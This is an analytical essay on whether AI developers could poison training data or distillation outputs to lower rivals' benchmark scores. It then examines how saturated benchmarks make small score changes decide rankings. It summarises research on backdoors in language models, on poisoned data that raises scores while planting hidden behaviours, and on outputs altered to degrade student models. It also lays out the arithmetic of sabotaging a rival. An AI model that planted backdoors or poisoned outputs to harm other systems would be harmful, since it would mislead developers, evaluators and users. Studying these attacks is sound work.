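Leaked answers usually raise a model's score, so a developer who wanted to lower a rival's score would have to plant text that makes the rival's model answer worse or makes people stop trusting its results. This is a form of data poisoning, which means placing text where others will train on it in order to change how their models behave. Separate scoring gives no protection against it, because the developer affects the rival's model during training, before it takes any test.

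The poisoning studies described below report no case of anyone planting data to lower a rival's benchmark score, and neither do the companies and agencies that have accused developers of copying models. But a successful attempt might go unnoticed, because most companies keep their training data private.

A developer could try four ways of planting data to lower a rival's score. For any of them to work, the harm has to reach the rival, spare the developer who planted the data, and be large enough to show in the rival's score.

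| What the planter does | To reach the rival | To spare the planter | To show in a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes wrong answers to test questions | The rival trains on them or finds them by search | The planter keeps them away from its own model | The rival learns wrong answers to many questions |
| Spreads text that weakens models generally | The rival collects the text and doesn't filter it out | The planter filters it out | The text outweighs a vast amount of good text |
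| Leaks correct answers | The rival trains on them | The planter's own model stays clean | Someone notices and discounts only the rival's score |
| Alters its own model's outputs | The rival trains on those outputs | Customers and evaluators still get normal outputs | The damage survives the rival's later training |

### The planter knows what to leave out

Text on the public web can reach everyone who collects it, including the planter. Suppose a planted text costs a model d points if the model trains on all of it, and proportionally less if the developer filters some of it out. The planter removes a share f from its own training data, and each rival removes a share g. The planter's standing relative to the average of its rivals then changes by

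(1 − g)d − (1 − f)d = (f − g)d

If no developer filters out the planted text, every model loses the same amount and the ranking stays the same. If the unfiltered text would lower a model's score by 2 points, a planter that removes 95% of it loses 0.1 points, while rivals that remove 10% lose 1.8, so the planter gains 1.7 points on each rival. The number of rivals doesn't change this gain, because the text lowers all their scores at once.

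A developer that plants data should be able to filter it out better than its rivals can, because it can keep a list of what it wrote. Its rivals have to recognise the text among billions of pages.

Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, analysed a similar advantage among firms that train a shared model without showing each other their data. Each firm sends updates to a central server, which averages them. In the simplest version, the firms are all trying to estimate the same number, and each firm's reward is

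average squared error of the other firms − λ × its own squared error

where λ is how much the firm cares about its own accuracy. Suppose the data of three firms suggest 9, 10 and 11, so the honest average is 10. The first firm reports 15 instead of 9. The server returns an average of 12, which misleads the other two. The first firm knows it added 6 to its own report, so it can correct for that and recover the true average of 10. Dorner and colleagues show that firms in this position often have reason to distort their reports so strongly that the collaboration becomes useless. They also show that payments which penalise cheating can make honesty worthwhile again.

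A developer that plants data on the open web has a weaker version of this advantage. The cheating firm knows exactly how its report entered the average, but planted text changes as it spreads. People quote it, other models rewrite it into synthetic data, and reworded copies get past filters, as they do with leaked test questions. The developer's list of planted text covers only what it wrote itself. The list would also be good evidence against the developer if it got out.

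### Wrong answers to test questions

Suppose model A would normally score 80%, and planted text leads it to the wrong answer on 5% of the questions. If those questions are no easier or harder for A than the rest, its score falls to 76%. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, the developer who planted the text would have to teach A wrong answers to about ten of them. A single wrong answer would lower A's score by at most about half a point.

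For a popular test, correct copies already on the web would also weaken the effect of the wrong answers. Developers' filters for leaked test questions would remove many of the wrong answers too, because a filter that searches for a question removes it whichever answer follows. A rival that filters carefully might therefore score no lower.

Text that resembles a test can in principle do damage, as the altered logic puzzles did to Olmo 3, but the researchers in that experiment fed the puzzles to the model directly. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* that someone who places text on websites has less control over whether developers collect it and whether it survives their processing. They leave the question of how well this would work to future research.

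A developer's planted answers could also mislead a rival's AI agent that searches the web during a test, even if the agent never trained on them. In experiments by Han and colleagues, search agents found copies of the test with its answers while working on about 3% of the questions. If all those copies had been wrong, and an agent with 80% accuracy had believed them, its score would have dropped by about 2.4 points, enough to decide a close ranking. But the developer's own agent might find the same pages unless the developer blocked them, and anyone else who read them could see that the answers were wrong.

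Wrong answers in the test's answer key would be much more effective, because they affect every model that takes the test. Wu and colleagues altered the labels of 10% of the examples in a test that asks whether short texts are positive, negative or neutral. Before any further training, a small Qwen model scored 56.5% on the clean version and 50.5% on the altered one, and a small Gemma model scored 52.0% and 46.8%. The wrong labels alone would be expected to lower scores by about that much. After training on the altered test, both models scored almost 100% on it. A developer could use this method to lower its rivals' scores and raise its own, but only if it made the test or had the maker's help, and outside groups could find the errors if the questions were public.

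### Poisoned text in the training data

Researchers have mostly studied whether attackers can get harmful material into training data and what that material can make a model do. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, a 2023 paper by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, examined ten popular datasets, mostly collections of images with captions. The datasets listed web addresses instead of storing the images, so the content at an address could change after the address was listed. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, they could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each dataset.

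The researchers knew of no real attack on a dataset of this kind. They warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted checks that the content still matches what the compilers originally saw. These checks partly fix this specific weakness, but developers still collect most of their text from websites that other people control.

Carlini and colleagues also note that random errors in training data do very little harm to large models, whereas a tiny amount of deliberately designed material can cause a specific mistake. Lowering a rival's benchmark score is harder than causing one such mistake, because the score averages over hundreds or thousands of different questions and a single mistake hardly changes it.

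The largest experiment on poisoning language models came two years later from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish only after a particular trigger phrase.

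The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training text, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

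The kind of backdoor in this result need not lower a rival's benchmark scores, because the model behaves normally without the trigger, as an attacker would want. Souly and colleagues checked this on another model, Pythia-6.9B, after adding a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. On eight standard benchmarks, its scores differed from those of the clean model by between −1.0 and +0.6 points, and the average difference was almost zero. Both models scored 62.6% on Winogrande, the pronoun test.

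In a smaller experiment, the poisoned model scored higher than the clean one. The researchers further trained a Llama model on 1,000 examples, 100 of which were poisoned in one version. On 100 easy science questions, the poisoned version scored 75% and the clean version 50%, compared with 95% for the original model. After the training, neither version answered with a letter as consistently as before, and the researchers suspect that the greater variety of the poisoned data helped that version keep more of its abilities.

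A backdoor could lower a benchmark score only if its trigger appeared in the test questions. But a model that produced gibberish on one test and did well on all the others would quickly attract attention.

Making a model worse at everything would probably take far more text. The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). It would take about 1.5 million of them to make up just 1% of the largest model's training text, and it is unclear whether 1% would noticeably lower the model's scores. Anthropic limits the conclusions of the 250-document study to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Further training on clean text also weakened the backdoors, and the researchers did not show that any would survive the full training that companies give a model before release.

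### Poison that raises the score

Developers often test training data on a benchmark before they use it for an expensive model. This gives them some protection against poisoned data that lowers the score, because such data is likely to fail the test, but none against poisoned data that raises it.

Wu and colleagues built poisoned data that raised a model's benchmark score and also gave it a hidden behaviour, such as rating any text about AI as negative. The data had both effects in all 30 combinations of three tests, two small models (3 and 4 billion parameters) and five ways an attacker's data could reach a developer. The hidden behaviour appeared in 82% to 100% of the cases where it was supposed to. Scores rose by 2 to 37 points even when the attacker supplied only the training data and left the test untouched.

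They ran each combination only once and did not test whether real developers would adopt the data. With another training method, which teaches a model to prefer some answers over others, the hidden behaviour appeared at most 30% of the time. Still, the experiment suggests that someone who wanted to sabotage a rival's product would do better to raise its benchmark score than to lower it. The rival might then move up the ranking with a model that misbehaves in use, and a separately scored benchmark would record this serious harm as an improvement.

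### Leaking the right answers

A developer could also plant data that raises a rival's score, hoping that others will then reject the score. Suppose A scores 80 and B scores 78. B's developer places correct answers where A's developer will collect them, and A's score rises to 84. If an evaluator notices and removes A from the ranking, B takes first place. Otherwise, B stays second and is six points behind instead of two.

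The gamble makes sense only for a developer who is already behind and cares more about rank than about the size of the gap. If B had been ahead, it could have lost first place because of the leak. The leak doesn't make A's model worse, so the harm depends entirely on what other people do afterwards.

A developer who planted test answers to discredit a rival would find it hard to get only that rival blamed. The answers would have to reach the rival's training data and stay out of everyone else's, but leaks on the web tend to spread. Someone would then have to detect the leak, and the available methods often fail. When OpenAI found signs of leaks in SWE-bench Verified, they affected models from three companies, including its own. OpenAI stopped using the test altogether and didn't disqualify any one model.

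A planted leak could still damage a company's reputation. Wu and colleagues mention press reports of allegations that some developers deliberately train on test questions to improve their rankings. A company facing such an allegation would struggle to show whether the questions entered its data by accident, through a rival or on purpose, especially if it refused to publish the data. Someone might exploit this difficulty, but there is no known example.

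### When the rival collects the data itself

A developer has little trouble getting planted data to a rival that trains on the outputs of the developer's model. In this kind of training, called distillation, a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" model, which is usually stronger. Companies routinely distill their own models into smaller ones, but many forbid competitors to distill them.

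In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude in violation of Anthropic's terms, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic said it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers.

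In September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named three more companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They reported that Moonshot AI had used significant amounts of Claude Fable 5's output to train Kimi K3. A model can therefore appear in the same rankings as a rival trained on its output. The agencies advised American companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the distillers benefit less. They also warned that distillers check the quality of the responses they collect for signs of such countermeasures.

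China has publicly rejected the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The same article cites a report that an American company, Thinking Machines, also used other developers' models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for one of its own models.

### Outputs that make a student worse

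Research on altering a model's outputs is the closest thing to direct evidence that planted data can lower a rival's benchmark score. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) aims to "poison distillation attempts", in which one model (the student) is trained on the outputs of another (the teacher). As the teacher writes, the method balances choosing words the teacher would normally be likely to produce against choosing words that will harm a student trained on them. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that on school mathematics problems the method lowered the student's accuracy by about 40% when the teacher's fell by 20%.

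Whether altered outputs harm a student model depends on which score is used as the baseline. Suppose the model scores 50 before distillation and would score 65 after learning from normal outputs. If altered outputs take it to 58, it has lost part of the benefit of copying but is still better than before. If they take it to 45, copying has made it worse.

Some experiments have produced that second outcome. In *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026), students learned from both the correct answers and the probabilities that the teacher assigned to possible next words. In some cases, students given the teacher's normal probabilities did better than students trained on the correct answers alone, while those given altered probabilities did worse than students trained on the answers alone. But many companies no longer give customers detailed access to these probabilities.

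More realistic methods alter the text itself. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) found that rewritten reasoning also lowered the performance of two students that were capable before distillation. Merely telling the teacher to write in dense technical language left the students within 3% of their normal accuracy. According to *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), a student still did worse when software paraphrased the altered text first.

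But these studies usually measure the student right after distillation, and real developers keep training it. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three weakened the student at first. After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the students from the two milder versions almost caught up with a student that had learned from normal outputs. They also did better than a model that had received reinforcement learning without distillation, so the poisoned outputs had helped them overall.

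The damage lasted only at the highest strength, where the teacher had become so bad that no customer would want it. Javaheri and colleagues think a company probably wouldn't accept even a 10% loss. Their student had only half a billion parameters, so the numbers may not carry over to commercial models. But the training they describe is realistic. OpenAI reported in a letter to a US congressional committee, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, that Chinese developers were already combining copied outputs with large-scale data cleaning and further training.

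Libon and colleagues also found that cleaning up the altered text before training raised the student's accuracy significantly, with no extra access to the teacher. They conclude that any claim that such a defence is effective must state what the distiller is able to do.

### Sparing customers and evaluators

Altering every output would also hurt the developer planting the data. If the losses of 20% and 40% were points on a benchmark, a teacher that gave everyone altered outputs would lose 20 points and the student would lose 40. In a ranking of five models, the student's loss would lower the average score of the teacher's four rivals by 10 points, so the teacher would fall 10 points relative to that average. A company therefore has to alter only the outputs it sends to suspected distillers, and it will sometimes suspect the wrong people.

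A company that alters its model's answers to suspected distillers could mistake benchmark evaluators for them and lower its own published score. Anthropic lists large volumes of repetitive requests about a narrow range of abilities as typical signs of distillation, and Epoch AI's 16 runs of GPQA Diamond amount to 3,168 very similar requests. The altered answers could also miss actual distillers. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have been buying records of other people's conversations with American models. Those people would have received normal answers, so the altered ones would never reach the buyer.

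The measures that companies describe in most detail withhold information instead of corrupting it. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the data distillers collected by about 90% to 99%. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, said the company restricted access to Claude's reasoning, blocked networks of intermediaries and banned tens of thousands of accounts. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes similar protection for its models' hidden reasoning. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract that reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer safeguards. Withholding outputs can deny a rival the benefit of copying, but it can't make the rival's model worse than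 it was before.

### The "fake_tools" setting in Claude Code

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic has also prepared to mislead distillers. On 31 March 2026, it accidentally published the readable source code of Claude Code, its program for writing software with Claude. The blogger alex000kim examined the code that day and found a setting for preventing distillation, which makes the program add an instruction labelled "fake_tools" to the requests it sends to Anthropic's servers. A separate switch controls whether this happens, and it applies only to certain sessions in Anthropic's own program.

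An agent such as Claude Code works with a list of tools, for example one that opens a file and one that runs a command. According to the blogger, the server adds fake tools to this list. Anyone who recorded the exchanges to train a competing agent would then collect misleading examples.

The published code ran on users' computers, so it shows the setting and the request but not what the server does with the request. The blogger's explanation of that step is an inference, though the label makes it plausible. The code also doesn't show whether Anthropic ever turned the feature on for customers, whether a rival trained on the results, or whether that training made any model worse. Libon and colleagues describe the feature as already in use, but their source is the same blog post. They also say that a second measure, which replaces some of Claude's text with summaries, is already in use, but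 according to the post only Anthropic's own staff would encounter it.

Even if a rival did train on fake tools, the effect on its scores would depend on the test. A model that tried to use those tools might waste steps on a coding benchmark, but there would be no reason to expect a lower score on GPQA Diamond, where it only has to choose an answer.

### Defence or harm to a competitor

Altering outputs can be seen as a way for a company to protect its own product. Rivals that train on other data are unaffected, and on this view, those that train on the altered outputs lose only data they had no right to take. Anthropic and OpenAI also argue that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities without the original model's safeguards.

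The case for calling it harm is strongest when the student ends up worse than it started. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) defines the goal of such methods as minimising the student's performance while keeping the teacher useful, which goes further than cancelling the benefit of copying. Cancelling that benefit would be enough to protect a company's product, but making the student worse would also weaken a competitor. The weakened model's users would suffer too, although they had no part in the copying.

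A developer who trains on the outputs may also have done nothing wrong. Customers share conversations with AI models online, and researchers collect them in public datasets. If some of those customers had received altered outputs by mistake, the damage could spread to developers who had no contact with the company.

Whether the model itself learns to harm rivals depends partly on how the company produces the altered text. Antidistillation sampling changes how the teacher model's words are chosen without changing its weights. Other methods, which Libon and colleagues list alongside it, train the teacher to write text that makes worse training data for student models. A model trained this way has learned to harm other models through what it writes, because its developer rewarded it for doing so. It would still have no way to lower a rival's score while taking a fixed test.

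## How saturated tests turn small differences into changes of rank

A test is saturated when the leading models score so near the maximum that it hardly separates them. By October 2026, the top five models on GPQA Diamond all scored between 95% and 97%. Teaching a rival one wrong answer lowers its score on that test by about half a percentage point, which could decide a rank among those five but would hardly matter if the leading models were ten points apart.

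### Why the gaps close faster than the noise

A model that halves its errors gains 20 points if it starts at 60%, but only 2 points if it starts at 96%. Chance affects the score in both cases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to measure this effect by treating a test's questions as a random sample from all the questions its makers could have asked. If a model would answer a share p of all those questions correctly, its score on a test of n questions will typically differ from p by about one standard error:

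standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model at 93% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the standard error is √(0.93 × 0.07/198), or about 1.8 percentage points. Roughly 95% of the model's results would fall within two standard errors, or between about 89.5% and 96.5%.

The noise does shrink towards the top of the scale, but the reward for improving shrinks faster:

| Starting score | Score with half the errors | Gain | Standard error at the start | Gain in standard errors |
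|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 20 points | 3.5 points | 5.7 |
| 80% | 90% | 10 points | 2.8 points | 3.5 |
| 93% | 96.5% | 3.5 points | 1.8 points | 1.9 |
| 96% | 98% | 2 points | 1.4 points | 1.4 |

If five equally able models each averaged 93% and made their errors independently, the highest score would exceed the lowest by about 4.2 points on average. A leaderboard would still rank the models from first to fifth. Real models tend to miss the same questions, so chance usually separates their scores by less.

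### Counting only the disagreements

Because models share the same hard questions, Miller recommends comparing them question by question. A question that both models get right, or both get wrong, is no evidence about which is better. Suppose A and B answer the 198 questions like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 180 | 6 |
| A wrong | 4 | 8 |

A leads by 186 to 184, or one point. If an evaluator treats the two scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), about 2.5 points. The paired version uses only u, the number of questions that A alone gets right, and v, the number that B alone gets right:

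standard error of the difference = √(u + v − (u − v)²/n)/n

With u = 6 and v = 4, this is 1.6 points. The comparison is now more precise without any extra testing, but a one-point lead is still well within the noise. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and ten tosses split six to four or more unevenly about three-quarters of the time.

The same reasoning sets a minimum for a convincing lead. If two equally good models disagree on five questions, there is a 6% chance that one of them wins all five. With six questions, the chance of a clean sweep is 3%. By the usual 5% standard, a single run of each model therefore can't establish a lead of fewer than six questions, or about 3 points on GPQA Diamond. If the trailing model wins any of the disagreements, the lead has to be larger.

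### The top of three tests in late 2026

LLM Reference's *GPQA* page lists GPQA Diamond results from Epoch AI's own runs. By October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 96.4%, followed by GPT-6 Astra (95.8%), Claude Sonnet 5.5 (95.6%), and Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol (both 95.4%). First and fifth place were one point apart, the equivalent of two questions.

Vals AI, another company that tests models, ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on its *GPQA Diamond* page in September, with 95.45%, and GPT-5.6 Sol second, with 95.20%. Vals AI asks each question with two kinds of prompt. If it averages the results, the gap between the two models is one answer out of 396. Three models with the same score, 93.43%, are listed seventh, eighth and ninth.

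The order also depends on who runs the test. These five models appear on both lists:

| Model | Vals AI | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 94.7% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.4% | 95.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93.9% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.4% | 94.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.9% | 93.1% |

No model's score differs by more than a point between the two lists, but Grok 4.6 ranks first of the five models on one and fourth on the other.

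The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has only two different scores for five models on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles than ARC-AGI-3. Astra and Claude Fable 5 scored 98.5%, and the other three, including Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, scored 97.5%. OpenAI used each model's best result at any effort setting, which somewhat increases the effect of luck on the scores.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, is less clearly saturated. OpenAI calls it saturated because Astra scored 97.6%, but Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2%, so the test still separates some leading models. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page, Tier 4 has only 43 problems, two of them public, and Astra's score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private ones. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, according to the same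 page.

Astra's lead of almost ten points over Fable 5.1 comes to four problems. Since Astra missed only one problem, the problems that only one of the two models solved must have split either four to nil or five to one in Astra's favor. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 12.5% of the time in the first case and 22% in the second. Even this lead falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance, while Astra's lead of ten problems over Opus 5 meets it easily.

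### Reruns, prompts and refusals

Running a test several times removes only part of the noise. Miller divides the variance (the square of the standard error) into one part that comes from which questions are on the test and another that comes from randomness in the model's answers. If a model answers each question K times, only the second part shrinks:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance within questions/K)/n

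In his example, the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Sixteen runs then cut the standard error to 61% of its single-run value, and unlimited runs would cut it only to 58%. Repeated runs appear to help less on GPQA Diamond, where the formula gives a standard error of 1.80 points for one run of Kimi K3 and LLM Reference lists 1.49 for the average of Epoch AI's runs.

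Miller's assumption that luck plays a part in which questions a test contains is the right one for a sponsor who wants a good scientific assistant, because that sponsor cares about questions that aren't on the test. The assumption doesn't apply if the aim is only to find out which model does better on these 198 questions. In that case the questions are fixed, and enough reruns would settle almost any order.

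A long test can also be less precise than it looks. DROP, a test of reading comprehension, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of them wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of an Anthropic model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Differences in set-up don't average out. Claude Fable 5 refuses some science questions as a safety measure, and Vals AI let another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer those instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 came second on GPQA Diamond this way, with 93.18%, but would have scored 55.56% if the refusals had counted as wrong answers. Software also affects scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra achieved its near-perfect result with special software that preserved the model's earlier reasoning between requests, while the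 standard software passed on only the notes the model kept.

Small exaggerations are hard to detect. Epoch AI compared developers' reported GPQA scores with its own results and found no significant differences. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch AI measured 84.5%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. The comparison is good evidence against large exaggerations, but it would have missed a one-point exaggeration, which would be enough to move the tenth model on Vals AI's list up to fifth.

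### When the answer key sets the ceiling

The highest honest score on a test may be well below 100%. If 5% of the answers in the answer key are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer scores 95%. A model can score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers, which it might do by guessing what the question's author had in mind or by remembering leaked answers.

LabIndex reports an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the questions in GPQA Diamond may be invalid. If the answer key were wrong on all of them, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 92%, but LLM Reference lists 24 models above that. Some of the invalid questions may be ambiguous, with an official answer that a good model can still guess, or the estimate may be too high. If neither is true, the leading models are getting some of their points by matching errors in the answer key.

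Another test gives clearer evidence of this. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audited a widely used collection of scanned documents that models sort into categories, and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. The best published model scores 98.8%, which means it disagrees with only 1.2% of the labels and must reproduce most of the wrong ones. It can learn these errors from the training pages, which include near-duplicates of about 35% of the test pages.

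As models improve, mistakes in the answer key make up a growing share of their apparent errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that about 75% of the errors models made on SVAMP, a test of simple arithmetic problems, were on badly written or mislabelled questions. When faulty questions account for most of the errors, the ranking depends largely on how each model happens to respond to them.

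Corrections have usually changed scores more than ranks:

- Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of FrontierMath's 350 problems in June 2026, or 42%. In a statement that appears in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, it reported that scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar.
- *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) studied image-recognition tests built from pictures that models get wrong. Accepting a corrected label alongside the original raised the best model's accuracy by 10.5 points. On one of these tests, about 95% of pairs of models stayed in the same order after the corrections.
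- Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that ten popular test sets had an average of at least 3.3% wrong labels. As *BigO(Bench)* (2025) recounts, correcting them didn't change the rankings on two of those sets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Smaller models overtook larger ones only when the researchers increased the share of previously mislabelled pictures by 5 or 6 percentage points, apparently because the larger models had learned more of the systematic mistakes in the training data.

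These results are reassuring about the order of strong and weak models, but less so about first place on a saturated test, because the 5% of pairs that swap are probably those whose scores were closest to begin with.

### How many tests have reached this point

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and found that 29 were highly saturated. They call a test saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test seems to allow. If the top scores are indistinguishable but still far below that ceiling, they call the test stagnated, since a better kind of model might outscore the rest.

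Their saturation index is e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the gap's standard error. An index of 1 means no gap, and they count 0.7 or more as high. They calculate the standard error as if a test with n questions had only √n, so that a few enormous tests don't dominate the results. Suppose the first model scores 90% and the fifth 88% on a test of 10,000 questions. The gap is 4.5 ordinary standard errors, so it is almost certainly real. But when they treat the test as having 100 questions, the gap is only 0.45 standard errors and the index is 0.82.

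The estimate that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated therefore depends on this choice. Akhtar and colleagues tried other versions of the formula, and the benchmarks stayed in much the same order. But when they changed how the number of questions counts, fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks kept the same category. GPQA Diamond's index is high either way. For the top five models in Epoch AI's runs, it is 0.98 with √n and 0.78 with the full 198 questions.

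They also found that larger tests tend to be less saturated, though the formula partly guarantees this. Among tests less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, but this difference could be due to chance. Keeping the questions private had no clear effect on saturation, but only four of the 60 tests were private.

Studies of voting leaderboards show that near ties make rankings much more fragile. On Chatbot Arena, Huang and colleagues could change the leader by removing two votes. After they took out every battle involving the second-placed model, changing the leader took 38 votes. With the second to fifth models gone, it took 63, still only about 0.1% of the total. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) tested adding and reversing votes as well as removing them,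 on Chatbot Arena and six other datasets. It found that changing under 1% of the comparisons could be enough to replace the top model.

### What a small attack is worth

Saturation doesn't give a model a way to harm a rival. On a fixed test, d is still zero however close the scores are. But if a model can harm a rival some other way, such as through a biased judge or a tampered answer key, a smaller drop in the rival's score may be enough to change the order.

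Suppose A is better than B by the same amount on every test, in the sense that its odds of a correct answer are twice as good. On a hard test of 200 questions, B gets 60% right (odds of 1.5 to 1) and A gets 75% (3 to 1). On a nearly mastered test, B gets 96% and A gets 98%. B's developer can either spoil five of A's correct answers or weaken A itself so that its odds are halved. If the errors are independent, B's chances of finishing ahead are roughly:

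| | Hard test | Nearly mastered test |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | under 0.1% | 12% |
| Five of A's answers spoiled | 0.3% | 62% |
| A's odds halved | 50% | 50% |

Spoiling five answers barely helps B on the hard test but makes it the favourite on the nearly mastered one. To catch up by improving, B would have to double its odds of answering correctly on either test. Saturation therefore makes the attack far more valuable without making honest improvement any easier.

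But only some attacks become more valuable. Weakening A is worth slightly less on the nearly mastered test, where B already had a 12% chance, because a loss of ability changes scores less near the ceiling, just as a gain does. Text that makes a rival's model generally worse would therefore have little effect on its score on a test that is easy for it. The main concern is attacks that remove points directly, such as marking correct answers wrong or cutting them off before the model finishes.

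A crowded ranking also limits what a developer gains by harming a rival. If the developer of the tenth model on Vals AI's list pushed one rival below it, the model would rise one place. Adding a point to the model's own score would lift it five places, and the developer could look for that point by trying other prompts or publishing the best of several runs. A developer is most tempted to harm a rival when its model is in second place with a clear gap behind it. Even then, the lead may be brief, since chance could reverse the order when someone reruns the test.

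### Ties, retirement and tests without a ceiling

The simplest remedy is to report ties. The Decoder did this in a January 2026 headline that put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google level, although GPT-5.2 was formally first on Artificial Analysis's combined index of tests. By contrast, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) reported that Google's model had topped a later version of the same index, though it led Claude Opus 5.5 by one point and GPT-6 Astra by two.

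Declaring ties removes the reward for small attacks only if tied models also share the money. If a sponsor splits a grant among all models within 3 points of the leader, A at 98% and B at 96% both get a share, and spoiling five of A's answers no longer changes whether B does. But a third model, at 94.5%, now gains from the same attack, because lowering A to 95.5% makes B the leader and brings the third model within 3 points. The jump in reward has moved from first place to the edge of the tied group, and only a reward that rises gradually with the score removes it.

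Vals AI has retired GPQA Diamond, keeping the old results but no longer testing new models on it. Retiring a test works less well when others keep using it. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May, but Epoch AI was still running new models on it in October, and OpenAI included it in Astra's launch table. Artificial Analysis dropped three older tests from its index in January, and the top score fell from 73 to 50. One of the three, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points.

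Akhtar and colleagues want organisers to decide in advance when they will retire or revise a test, and to publish margins of error with the scores. They also recommend larger tests, but halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, and treating a gap between 96% and 97% as real would take about 2,600 questions without pairing. They point out that saturation can be good news. If a test is sound and models have mastered what it measures, the organisers have no reason to make it rank them.

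Epoch AI suggests giving up at least one feature of the classic tests. Those tests use only text, take experts a few hours at most, are easy to grade and contain nothing that experts can't do. Epoch AI gave leading models photographs of the parts for a piece of IKEA furniture and asked which step of the manual first used each one, and the best model got about 40% right. Other tests have no obvious ceiling, such as making a numerical program run as fast as possible or solving open mathematical problems whose solutions a computer can check. Epoch AI warns that such tests take more time and money to build.

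Close results can still occur without a ceiling. In the September Vending-Bench Arena games, Grok 4.7 finished so close behind Claude Opus 5.5 that losing $500 to bad advice would have put Opus below Grok. Epoch AI also suggests testing models on long runs of strategy games such as *Magic: The Gathering*. If the ranked models play each other, such a test removes the ceiling but lets each model harm its rivals. Organisers can avoid this by having every model play the same fixed opponent from outside the ranking.

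## When money and computing power follow the ranking

A narrow lead can bring in a lot of money if a sponsor funds only a fixed number of models. If there is money for two, the developer in third place gets some only if one of the top two falls, so it gains from a rival's fall whatever the cause. The models are still scored separately, and no model can lower a rival's score during the test, but the developer may have other ways to make a rival fall.

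### Three ways to hand out the money

Suppose four models take a fixed test. A scores 80, B 75, C 74 and D 60. The sponsor could pay for each point, fund every model above a threshold, or fund the top two. C's developer could do nothing, add 2 points to C's score, or find some way to take 2 points off B's. This is what it would receive:

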